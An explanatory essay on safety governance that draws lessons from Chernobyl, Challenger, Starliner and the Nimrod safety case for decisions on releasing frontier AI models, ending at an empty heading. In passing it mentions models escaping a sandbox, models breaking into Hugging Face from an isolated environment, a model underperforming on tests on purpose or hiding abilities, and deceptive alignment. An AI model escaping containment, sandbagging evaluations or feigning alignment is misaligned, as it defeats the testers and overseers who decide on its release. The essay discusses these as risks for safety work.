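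At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, an activity counts as special if it is either complex or infrequently performed, according to Salem Study System's *Evaluation of Special Tests or Evolutions*, a set of draft study notes for operators. A practice question in Salem Study System's *Special Test or Evolution Screening* gives the example of a test that could, if workers get it wrong, make the plant lose decay heat removal, the cooling a reactor still needs after it shuts down.

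A senior line manager at Salem makes sure staff screen activities against the trigger, and a coordinator works out whether the test needs special controls. The operating shift's managers then approve the start. The study notes warn exam candidates not to confuse these roles. Separating them makes sense because the person who planned a test weeks earlier may not know the plant's current state.

The US Department of Energy's *Infrequently Performed Tests or Evolutions* (1993) sets out what should happen before such work begins. Everyone involved attends a briefing on what harm the test could do and what to do if problems arise. Supervisors confirm that their crews have written guidance and training and, if the test falls outside normal procedures, that others have reviewed and approved it. The department also wants faulty equipment reviewed "in the aggregate", because several small faults may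 together leave operators unable to respond to an emergency.

A briefing has to cover the point at which the work must stop. In March 2003, workers at the Hope Creek plant were shutting down a reactor slowly by inserting the control rods one at a time, instead of pressing the two buttons that insert them rapidly, as was usual. A valve opened unexpectedly, cool water rushed in, and the reactor's power rose from 6.5 to 13.5 per cent in about 25 seconds. The written procedure told operators to press the two buttons immediately in such conditions, but they let the surge pass and carried on. They had the means and the authority to stop, but their briefing had skipped what to do if things went wrong.

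Rehearsal can fail in a similar way. Workers at the Millstone plant practised a turbine test on a simulator several times in 2011, with a second worker checking each one. During the real test, one of them flipped three switches the wrong way and the checkers missed it. Further mistakes followed, and the reactor's power rose uncontrollably by nearly 8 per cent. Nobody had made a mistake in the rehearsals, so the checkers had not practised catching one. Lochbaum suggests that instructors have workers make deliberate errors, much like the flaws planted in a drill for a release panel.

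Automatic systems also back up the operators. When a crew at the Pilgrim plant lost control of a start-up in May 2011, with power doubling every 20 seconds, these systems inserted all the control rods within seconds. Lochbaum believes that the special measures have reduced mistakes, but he concedes that nobody can count how many they prevented. The case for them therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and on what went wrong when crews skipped some of the measures.

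### The Chernobyl test

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of its electrical equipment. Emergency diesel generators take time to start after a plant loses power, and engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that was still spinning down could drive the pumps in the meantime. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events*, staff had run this type of test the year before, but the power fell off too fast, so they decided to repeat it with new voltage regulators. Because they thought of it as a test of the non-nuclear part of the plant, the test team did not coordinate properly with the people responsible for reactor safety, and nobody alerted the operators to the nuclear risks.

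A trigger like Salem's might have caught this test, but only if somebody had recognised it as a reactor test. The test did have a written programme, but the official Soviet report, which Nuclear News quoted in 1986, said that its section on safety measures "was drafted in a purely formal way". Investigators later found the same fault in the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft. Anatoly Dyatlov, the nuclear plant's deputy chief engineer, conceded in Nuclear Engineering International that the programme's safety section looked blank, but maintained that staff had taken all the necessary safety measures.

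In 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers repeated much of the early criticism that the Chernobyl operators had broken rules, but they withdrew several of the charges in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). One charge was that the operators had improperly blocked the emergency cooling system. The rules allowed this with the chief engineer's agreement, which he had given, and it was an approved step in the test. But the plant then ran at half power for about 11 hours with the system blocked, which was not part of the plan he had approved. The advisers doubted that this affected the accident, but they considered it a sign that the plant had no safety culture.

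The operators also lacked usable stopping criteria. Their reactor's power fell to 30 megawatts, and they went ahead with the test within the hour. The advisers had earlier written that normal procedures forbade continuous operation below 700 megawatts, but they later found that there was no such rule and that there clearly should have been.

A different limit did exist, on the reactivity margin, which is roughly how much control the rods still in the core could exert. The crew had let the margin fall below that limit. However, the computer that calculated the margin took 10 to 15 minutes, stood some 50 metres from the control console and became unreliable during the test. The operators also thought the limit was there to help them balance power across the core, and did not know that a low margin could make the reactor dangerously unstable. A stopping criterion is of little use if the crew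 cannot check it in time or does not know what it protects against.

Even shutting the reactor down was dangerous, because inserting fully withdrawn control rods first displaced water from the lower part of the core, which briefly increased the reaction there. Engineers had discovered this at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983. The chief design organisation told other plants that it would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but it never did, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never occur. The IAEA advisers concluded that the emergency shutdown may well have been the decisive factor in the accident. An organisation therefore has to test its means of stopping an operation in the conditions in which it would need them.

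### How NASA certified a shuttle flight

NASA's flight readiness review relied on written certificates that passed up through four levels of management. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described how it worked in 1986:

1. At Level IV, each contractor certified in writing that its own parts were ready to fly.
2. At Level III, NASA's project managers reviewed those certificates and endorsed them.
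3. At Level II, the programme manager in Houston received a certificate for every element of the shuttle.
4. At Level I, an associate administrator chaired the final review, about two weeks before launch.

A mission management team took over responsibility 48 hours before launch. It met the day before launch to close open items and discuss new problems.

Under this arrangement, people who knew each part signed for it, but senior managers learned only what the levels below passed on. Since 1982, NASA had classed the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets as parts with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. After hot gas damaged a seal in 1985, the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until somebody resolved the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The managers at Levels I and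 II did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone, but the commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of paperwork for Challenger's last flight.

### Challenger

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard that the next morning would be unusually cold. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and no O-ring on an earlier flight had been colder than 53°F (12°C). Cold rubber is stiffer and seals more slowly. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F.

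NASA's managers had some technical grounds for objecting. Soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F (24°C), so cold was not the only cause. The engineer Roger Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern, but said that the leak on the coldest flight had been much worse and that he and a colleague had been trying to get better data since October.

George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. That gave Thiokol something close to a veto. Its staff left the call for a planned five-minute discussion and returned half an hour later. During the break, the senior vice president, Jerry Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided in favour of launching. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room had spoken for it. Challenger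 broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

Lund later told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not. The difference matters most when data are missing. Having no flights below 53°F is a reason to wait if engineers must show that a launch is safe, but it leaves them with nothing to present if they must show that it is unsafe.

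The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that proving failure was impossible. Five of the joints held, so a proof that every seal would fail would have been wrong. Boisjoly could reasonably claim only that the cold made failure more likely, and that should have been enough to stop the launch.

Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of NASA's shuttle project office in Alabama, had recommended alerting the Level II programme manager to Thiokol's concerns. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, testified that he decided against it. Boisjoly did not take the matter further either, because he accepted that managers were entitled to overrule him. The Presidential Commission concluded that the people responsible for the launch would very probably have postponed it if they had known all the facts. That judgement is untestable but plausible, since even Hardy would not overrule the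 contractor.

### How dissent travels upward

NASA now has a route for objections like Boisjoly's. Its *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines a formal dissent as a substantive disagreement that an individual considers important enough for higher management to review and decide promptly. An engineer who loses an argument can appeal one level at a time, up to NASA's administrator. Three technical authorities (engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine) guide the dissent through the process.

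Under an earlier version, in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, the two sides produce a memorandum where appropriate, a representative of each view approves it, and it goes to the next level of management. The objector therefore does not have to rely on an opponent's summary. Writing the memorandum also forces both sides to agree on what they disagree about. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, this helps the next level decide efficiently even if the two sides do not settle the matter themselves. The objector still has to start the process by telling the decision-maker that the objection is formal.

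### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station in June 2024 on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the crew could dock only after four of them recovered. NASA and Boeing spent the summer studying whether the capsule could safely bring the astronauts home, and NASA decided to return it without them. Starliner landed empty in September, and the astronauts came back on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

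NASA commissioned an independent investigation in February 2025 and published the results a year later. The Space Review's *We failed them* summarises the 312-page report, which drew on 66 interviews for its account of the organisation. The investigators found that thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier, uncrewed flights, and that NASA had accepted the risk of flying people without resolving the thrusters' overheating problem. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), NASA's administrator called the justification for the flight inadequate and blamed schedule pressure from more than thirty planned launch attempts. The decision to launch with a crew was therefore worse than the decision about the crew's return.

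The investigators also found some of the same pressures as in 1986. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Others saw optimistic presentations as lobbying, and one compared voicing opposing views to "pushing a rock uphill". Staff who worked for neither Boeing nor the NASA programme that oversaw it felt particularly excluded, Scientific American reported. NASA had wanted two companies that could carry astronauts, and it later acknowledged that this aim had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

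The formal dissent process did little to relieve this pressure. When rumours of dissents spread in the summer of 2024, NASA officials said there was nothing to dissent from because there was no consensus yet, according to The Space Review. Officials later described the final decision as unanimous and the debate as not especially heated. Both accounts can be true, since people may shout at each other for weeks and then agree. But if people can formally dissent only once there is a decision to oppose, the process gives them little protection while managers are still signalling which answer they want.

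It was also unclear who would decide, and when. Meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case the decision was made there. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, traced part of the confusion to NASA's failure to declare a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" after docking. A prompt declaration would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide.

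Unlike in 1986, NASA had time to wait. The astronauts were safe on the station and had another way home, whereas Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation in half an hour on the night before launch. Starliner's safe landing is weak evidence that NASA was too cautious, because another thruster failed on the way down and left only one that could do the same job. The investigators wrote that losing that one as well would have killed a crew.

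### What AI developers can borrow

Much of this applies to AI deployment decisions. Whether a deployment needs special authorisation should depend on what the system will be able to do and reach, whatever the project is called. An AI company may treat connecting an agent to its payroll system as an IT task, just as the Chernobyl staff treated their test as electrical. A developer could require special authorisation for the first model at a new capability threshold, for any restart after a safety failure, and for any new access to critical systems. It also needs a way to declare that an operation already under way has become abnormal, a declaration NASA failed to make with Starliner.

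The decision then needs a named owner, so that everyone knows who decides and at which meeting. As at Salem, someone else should check the conditions on the day and approve the start. The owner should not be able to waive a condition without telling the next level up. Mulloy could waive conditions this way, and his superiors did not know there was a problem.

Before work starts, the owner should set stopping criteria that staff can measure quickly enough to act on. A developer that resumes training after a model has escaped its sandbox might specify that the run stops if the model contacts any outside server, or if monitoring is down for five minutes. The engineer on duty, even overnight, should be able to stop the run without calling anyone, and should have practised doing so. Staff should also test the stop on the real system, because cutting off an agent halfway through a job could leave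 a database or a software update in a worse state.

Dissent needs protection from the start of the discussion. Objectors should write their objections in their own words, and no intermediary should be able to withhold them from the person who decides. People should also be able to object to a missing test or an unrealistic deadline before there is a decision to oppose. Some AI companies have their own vetoes and dissent reports, and how much these protect an objector depends on who receives them.

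Finally, the default should be not to proceed. Missing evidence then counts against a release, and a reviewer who points out that something is untested does not also have to prove that it will cause harm. The default should not require proof that a new system is completely safe, because nobody can provide that and every release would be blocked. Thiokol's engineers asked only that NASA stay within the range of temperatures it had experience with until they had better data. An AI developer can similarly begin with a few users and limited access, and widen both as evidence comes in.

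The default is also harder to apply when doing nothing carries risks. Wilmore and Williams still had to come home, and withdrawing a model overnight could harm a hospital that relies on it. The owner should therefore decide in advance which state is the safe fallback.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In all three cases, somebody knew about the fault. Soviet engineers knew what the control rods could do, Thiokol's engineers knew about the seals, and tests before Starliner's first flight in 2019 had shown that its thrusters might overheat. Better communication might have prevented all three failures, but it would help an AI developer much less if a new model had an ability that nobody thought to test for, because no engineer would have a warning to pass on.

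Physical systems surprise people too, but engineers usually understand enough of the physics to know what to measure. For example, cold rubber seals slowly, and cool water increases the power of a reactor like Hope Creek's. An AI developer can set a limit on a model's score in a hacking test, but a low score may only mean that the testers used the model badly. Nuclear crews can rehearse on a simulator of their control room. An AI company can rehearse its emergency response, but it can't simulate equally well what millions of users will do with a model. A shuttle flight or a turbine test is over within days, while a released model may stay in use for years, so the developer's stopping criteria have to keep working long after the launch team has moved on.

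The largest difference between nuclear plants and frontier AI developers is external regulation. An American nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has rules on inspections, record-keeping and the immediate reporting of certain events. NRC inspectors also follow a set procedure to evaluate licensed operators at work in the control room (NRC, 2024). No comparable body licenses frontier AI developers in the United States, and even California's law on safety frameworks does not require them to get a licence before releasing a model.

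NASA is a closer match to an AI developer because it approved its own flights, and its record shows how badly an organisation can do that under schedule pressure. But NASA bought its boosters from Thiokol and its capsule from Boeing, so one organisation had to convince another before a launch. An AI developer that builds, tests and releases a model does not have to convince anyone outside the company. Its executives can also rewrite the trigger for special authorisation when it becomes inconvenient, unless someone else has the power to stop them.

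## The safety case: an argument for one decision

When the default is not to proceed, someone has to show why a particular release should go ahead. Operators of British nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives inspectors the adage "assume it's unsafe until proven safe". This puts the burden of proof on those who would proceed, as Thiokol's engineers wanted.

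### An argument without a track record

Before 1974, British law on workplace safety consisted largely of detailed rules for each industry. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* recounts that officials wrote these rules in reaction to accidents and could not keep them up to date with new technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set goals and left organisations to work out how to meet them. Nuclear licensing had required safety cases since 1965. Offshore oil followed in 1992, after an explosion and fires on the Piper Alpha platform had killed 167 people.

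A detailed rule records what people learned from earlier accidents, so it offers little help with a decision that has no precedent. A safety case instead sets out what could go wrong with a particular system in a particular setting, what prevents it, and the evidence for these claims. A reviewer can then inspect each step of the argument, even if nobody has made a similar decision before.

Past experience can still serve as evidence if the writers argue that it applies, for example that a filter which stopped attackers on the previous model will also stop them on a more capable one.

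The Military Aviation Authority makes a similar distinction between civil and military flying. Airlines operate in a stable, well-understood setting, so the manufacturer, the maintenance firm and the airline can each argue for the safety of their own part. Military tasks vary so much that one operator has to argue for the safety of the whole. The first model to reach a new capability threshold is more like the military aircraft, because neither its abilities nor its uses are settled.

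### What the argument adds to other documents

The method came to frontier AI in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers write a safety case before a major decision such as a deployment, and Clymer and colleagues made a related proposal the same year. Buhl and her co-authors insist that the case show that the system is safe enough, not just that the developer used the best available tests.

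Suppose a model solves 12 of 100 difficult hacking tasks. The test report records the score and how the testers obtained it. The system card gives the score and describes the safeguards. The compliance checklist has a tick beside "cyber evaluation completed", and the developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards only for scores above 20. A reader of all four documents still would not know why a model that solves 12 tasks, or 19, could not do serious harm.

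In a safety case, the developer must argue that the tasks resemble what real attackers do, that the testers got the model's best performance, and that 20 is the right limit. On the limit, Buhl and colleagues are explicit that a developer must justify its framework as well as show that it followed it.

A document titled "safety case" may contain no argument. The Military Aviation Authority found that too many safety cases were just collections of evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to a claim. It therefore distinguishes the case from the safety case report, which summarises the argument and evidence at one point in time and which an organisation can have without having a case.

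### The parts of a case

Buhl and colleagues illustrate the parts of a safety case with a sketch for a widely available model. The scope is the system the case covers and the conditions in which it covers it. In the sketch, the system is a model with a trillion parameters, and the conditions are that anyone with a free account can use it and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff.

The top claim is what the writers want to establish. In the sketch, it is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Sub-claims divide the top claim into parts small enough to check. Here, each sub-claim is that the model lacks a particular dangerous ability.

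The argument explains why the sub-claims, if true, establish the top claim, and why each piece of evidence supports its sub-claim. The evidence in the sketch includes test results, a report from outsiders who tried to provoke dangerous behaviour, and expert advice on where to set the limits. In his slides *Safety Cases*, the safety engineer Tim Kelly (2011) gave one reason to spell out the argument: developers know more about their products than regulators do, so they need to bring out the assumptions and judgements hidden in their evidence. An important assumption in the sketch is that better prompting and tools will improve the model by no more than a stated margin. If the improvement exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

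A defeater is a reason that, if true, would invalidate a step in the case. Suppose the evidence is a low score on a test of biological knowledge. The model may have done badly on purpose, which would make the score misleading. Or the test may have covered the wrong topics, so that even an accurate score would not support the claim. The writers can respond to a defeater with new evidence, a narrower claim or a change to the system. If none of these works, they should leave the defeater in the case for the decision-maker to see.

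Writers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Two notations are common. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is named after its three kinds of element. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a claim is called a goal, the reasoning that divides it into smaller goals is called a strategy, and a reference to evidence is called a solution.

A diagram can reveal an unsupported claim, but it can also impress people who have not followed its argument. The British judge Charles Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled GSN drawings yards long and warned of "false comfort in complexity". He also pointed out that the top goal of a GSN diagram is normally that the system is safe, so people who start by writing it down may collect only what supports it.

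### A small case for forty testers

Imagine a developer whose new model finds and exploits weaknesses in software better than any earlier one. It wants to let 40 outside security researchers use the model for six weeks to learn what it can do. The scope is one fixed version of the model, on the developer's own servers, working inside a sealed network. The top claim is that the trial will not lead to serious damage to any computer system outside that network. The argument needs four premises:

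| Premise | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the 40 researchers can use the model. | Signing in requires a physical key, and a hired security firm tried for two weeks to get in and failed. | The firm tested the sign-in page, but a researcher could lend a colleague the key. |
| 2. No researcher will use it to attack anyone. | The researchers passed background checks and signed contracts, and staff read every request within a day. | Background checks find only people who already have a bad record. |
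| 3. The model cannot get out of the sealed network. | Engineers told the model to send data out, and it failed in all 500 attempts. | The model may find a way out during a longer task. |
| 4. No other route leads from the trial to serious damage. | Staff and two outside experts spent a day listing routes and found only the three above. | A thief could steal an honest researcher's notes on weaknesses in real software. |

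The defeater for the third premise is realistic, since the models that broke into Hugging Face had also started in an isolated test environment. The fourth premise is the easiest to forget because it is about the argument itself, but without it the writers have shown only that three particular things will not happen.

The stolen notes would make the fourth premise false, and more evidence would not help, but the developer can change the trial. If the researchers work only on software written for the trial, with weaknesses that exist nowhere else, their notes are useless to a thief. A dishonest researcher could still paste in code from a real product, so the second premise is still necessary. The developer also learns less from this trial about how the model performs on real software.

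### How doubt accumulates

Suppose the developer is 90 per cent confident in each premise, which sounds reassuring. If the premises are independent, the chance that all four hold is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66 per cent.

If the four premises are not independent, the developer can be sure only that the probability of all four holding is at least 60 per cent. If the trial could go in 100 equally likely ways, each premise would fail in ten of them. At least one premise would fail in 40 of the 100 if no two ever failed together, leaving 60 in which all four held, whereas all four would hold in 90 if they always failed together.

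In general, *n* premises with confidence *p* in each hold together with probability *p*ⁿ if they are independent, and with at least 1 − *n*(1 − *p*) otherwise, or zero if that is negative. Larger cases suffer badly:

| Premises | Confidence in each | All hold, if independent | All hold, guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 66% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0% |
| 20 | 90% | 12% | 0% |
| 4 | 99% | 96% | 96% |
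| 20 | 99% | 82% | 80% |

The missing 34 per cent in the independent case is the chance that at least one premise is false, in which case the argument no longer supports the top claim. It is not the chance of a disaster, since a researcher might lend out a key without anything bad following.

Even if the developer became certain of one premise, that only the 40 researchers could use the model, its confidence in the whole argument would rise only to 73 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the developer would need to be almost 99 per cent confident in every premise.

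When one safeguard backs up another, the argument needs only one of them to hold. Suppose the sign-in system has a 10 per cent chance of letting an intruder through, and the staff who read the requests have a 20 per cent chance of missing the intruder before any harm is done. If the two safeguards fail independently, the chance that both fail is 2 per cent. But if the same stolen password opens the model and lets the intruder delete the record of requests, the backup adds nothing and the chance that both fail is 10 per cent. Writers therefore have to argue that their safeguards are independent as well as strong.

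Doubt about the argument also limits how small a risk a developer can credibly claim. The limit in the sketch above was one in ten million per year. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong and that, if it is wrong, the model has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing such an event. Those two figures alone give a risk of one in a million per year, ten times the limit. No test result can justify a claim to meet the limit unless the developer is also extremely sure of its reasoning.

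These percentages are all judgements, and people who have worked on a model for a year may say 90 per cent when 70 would be fairer. The estimates still help to find the weakest premise and compare two designs of the same trial.

### Putting a case to use

In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and the decision-maker receives it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes much the same process. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by the institute's Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, the writer sends the case to a red team, a group whose job is to attack it. Both the red team and the decision-maker can send the case back with criticisms or pass it on.

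A developer can use a safety case to check whether an upcoming system meets the commitments in its safety framework. An engineering team can consult a case that is still evolving to decide whether to train a model to refuse requests about stealing from banks. When somebody publishes a way around a model's safeguards, the response team can check whether the case already allowed for it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have mentioned safety cases in their frameworks, and OpenAI has guidelines for safety cases in training.

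The argument a developer needs depends on how capable the model is. In the 2024 sketch, the argument is that the model is safe because it cannot do serious harm even if it tries. For more dangerous models, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing that safeguards work, as in the trial with 40 testers, or that the model will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to show reliably that such models are safe.

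The institute's researchers wrote that full and correct safety cases for frontier AI are not yet possible. They did not know how to word the top claim, how to measure confidence in an argument, or whether future models might hide their abilities from testers. A partial case that looks complete may do more harm than having none, but one with visible gaps can still help because a decision-maker can respond to a gap with a smaller release.

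Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but that there is little empirical evidence for this. They also cite critics who say safety cases give false assurance. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the engineer Nancy Leveson as probably the most prominent of these critics. The best-known example of false assurance is the safety case for an aircraft that caught fire the year after the case was completed.

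### The loss of Nimrod XV230

XV230 was the first of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft to enter service, in 1969. On 2 September 2006 it had just refuelled in mid-air over Helmand province in Afghanistan when a fire broke out in the lower fuselage. The crew could not reach that area, which had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It was Britain's largest loss of service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War.

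Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints its executive summary. The aircraft's fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a duct that carried very hot air. Manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969, added an air-conditioning unit that used it in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Together, these changes meant that fuel could overflow near a duct that stayed hot throughout the flight.

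From September 2002, regulations required a safety case for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the Nimrod review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

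The finished case contained statements about the aircraft that were simply false. The Military Aviation Authority lists several of them:

- Its writers relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the affected area, but there was none.
- They stated that the hot duct was in use only while the engines started. Crews used it routinely throughout the flight.
- They counted on insulation around the hot ducts, although it had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing altogether in others.
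- They put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006, the fleet's operational aircraft had about one such leak a fortnight.

Anyone who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected most of these errors. But Haddon-Cave found that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped to write the case, and that very few people there knew it existed. It was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

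BAE Systems also handed over the case unfinished, with 40 per cent of the hazards still "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The hot duct, hazard H73, was both. At meetings in 2004, the company gave its customer the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the company's reports. The ministry's team then classified the risk from the duct as "Tolerable".

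The review traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people involved relied on that record instead of an argument and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already knew. The record was poor evidence because more than half of the Nimrod's years in service came before the refuelling equipment of 1989, and by 2005 the aircraft were old and flying more missions. It also included warnings, such as a long history of leaks and the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004.

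The review concluded that a case drawn up with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. That judgement is persuasive, even allowing for hindsight, because the necessary facts were available. Crews knew how they used the duct, and previous flights had shown that fuel could overflow during refuelling and seep back into the fuselage.

Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, and he wanted to keep them. He recommended that the services write them in-house, give maintainers and operators a major role, and keep them short enough to read. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that people would think about managing risk and stop assuming safety, but the Ministry of Defence kept the old name.

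### The critique from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise AI safety cases for departing from the established practice they are named after. All three work at the University of York, a centre of research on safety cases. Buhl, Clymer and others recommended safety cases partly because dangerous industries use them. The critics argue that this reason carries weight only if AI developers also adopt those industries' techniques.

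The York researchers object mainly to the timing of AI safety cases. In established practice, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired, but most AI versions justify a finished model just before its release. The researchers compare this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the absence of crashes during tests is only part of the argument. They think no other safety-critical industry would accept a developer's claim that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong.

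They also criticize how AI researchers build their arguments. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. Other researchers propose a separate safety case for pretraining, which the critics think would hide how one stage of development affects the next. The critics fear the result will be "paper safety", meaning documents that merely confirm a decision, as in the Nimrod case.

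Their remedy is to build the case on continuous risk management:

1. The developer identifies hazards before and during development, and records them in a hazard log with the actions it is taking.
2. It eliminates each hazard if it can. Otherwise it makes harm less likely or less severe.
3. A named risk owner decides whether to accept the residual risk. In Britain, the usual standard is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which lets the owner stop when further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.
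4. The safety case then explains why these steps, taken together, make the system acceptably safe.

Feakins and colleagues work through the risk that a model helps somebody make weapons of mass destruction. The developer cannot remove all the relevant knowledge from the training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner may then have to accept a side effect of training on human feedback, such as more flattery of users. Their GSN diagram covers this hazard and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. It includes controls from development, deployment and the period after release. The diagram is an illustration with two hazards, so it does not show how a developer would demonstrate that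 it had found the others.

Defenders of AI safety cases could reply that the gap is smaller than it looks. The 2024 proposal used deployment as its main example but also mentioned decisions about whether to start training, and the AI Security Institute describes a safety case that evolves throughout development. The critics acknowledge that some of this work covers earlier stages, but they find the coverage too brief.

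A stronger reply is that AI developers have to rely on tests because they cannot calculate a model's abilities from its training data and methods the way an engineer can calculate a wing's maximum load from its design. The York researchers themselves expect many quantitative methods from other industries to work poorly for frontier AI, and note that the field has few agreed standards and no settled list of hazards.

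ALARP also fits poorly where the possible harm is extreme. If the harm were infinite, as the critics observe would seem to be true of human extinction, no safety measure would ever cost too much, and the risk owner could never stop adding them. The critics suggest that ALARP eases the problem of infinite severity, but a developer would still need to set and defend a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe, like the one in the 2024 sketch.

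Finally, defenders can question whether established practice deserves such deference. An experienced aircraft manufacturer produced the Nimrod safety case under a formal safety case regime. Buhl and colleagues note the lack of evidence that safety cases work, citing earlier research by Habli, one of the three critics. *Safety Cases* (2020) says that better evidence would require, among other things, an account of how safety cases are supposed to meet people's needs and what it looks like when that process is going badly.

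None of these replies answers the objection about timing. The developer with 40 testers could respond to a defeater by changing the trial because the trial had not begun. If the developer had started writing the case the day before the trial, with the invitations already sent, it could only have admitted the problem or explained it away. According to the Military Aviation Authority, Kelly calls the second outcome an "apologetic safety case". AI developers will need to rely heavily on tests for now, but they can decide before training what those tests would have to show.

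### Telling an argument from paperwork

Nimrod and the York critique both suggest ways to check whether a safety case contains a real argument. One is to look for changes it led to, such as another test, a narrower release or a stronger safeguard. If there were none, the writers were probably recording a decision that someone had already made. Another is to ask the writers what result would have made them recommend against release. If they cannot name one, the outcome did not depend on the evidence.

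A reviewer should then choose the worst hazard and be able to trace it to the evidence within minutes. According to Haddon-Cave, safety cases often give trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, which makes the important claims hard to find. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns of a subtler fault, in which an unsupported assumption near the beginning is treated as established fact in later chapters. For example, an AI safety case might first say "we believe the testers got the best out of the model" and later say "the model cannot do this".

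The description of the system also has to match the system that people will use. A reviewer can check this by talking to the engineers who run it. For example, the case may describe a filter at its strictest setting, although the operations team loosened it last month after customers complained. The Nimrod duct that was supposedly in use only while the engines started was a similar mismatch. The case has to remain accurate after the decision too, and an approval should lapse when its premises stop being true.

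Reviewers should look separately at a case's unfinished items and check whether the top claim depends on them. A case with none is suspicious if the system is new, and a case with many may not yet support a decision. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has seen operators move problems they should have solved into an action plan with no firm dates. The trial with 40 testers could go ahead with an unfinished user manual, but not with an unfinished test of the sealed network.

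It also matters who wrote the case and who challenged it. The main risks listed in the Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* include having the wrong people write the case and separating it from everyday practice. Consultants who have never used a model may write a coherent argument that doesn't describe the actual system. Reviewers need different skills from writers, because they have to find what is missing.

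One way to check whether reviewers examined the safety case is to ask for their objections and the writers' answers. An audit of the process will not reveal this. At the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, years before the Nimrod review, a former railway inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. QinetiQ could sign off the Nimrod case without reading the reports, but it could not have listed specific objections to them.

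## Who decides, who can veto, and where the burden of proof lies

A reviewer who finds a serious flaw in a safety case can stop a release only if they have the authority to do so, and AI developers differ in whom they give that authority to. Developers also need a rule for deciding when the evidence is unclear. An executive who may approve a release unless someone shows that it is dangerous will approve more releases than one who must first be shown that it is unlikely to be dangerous.

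### Four roles

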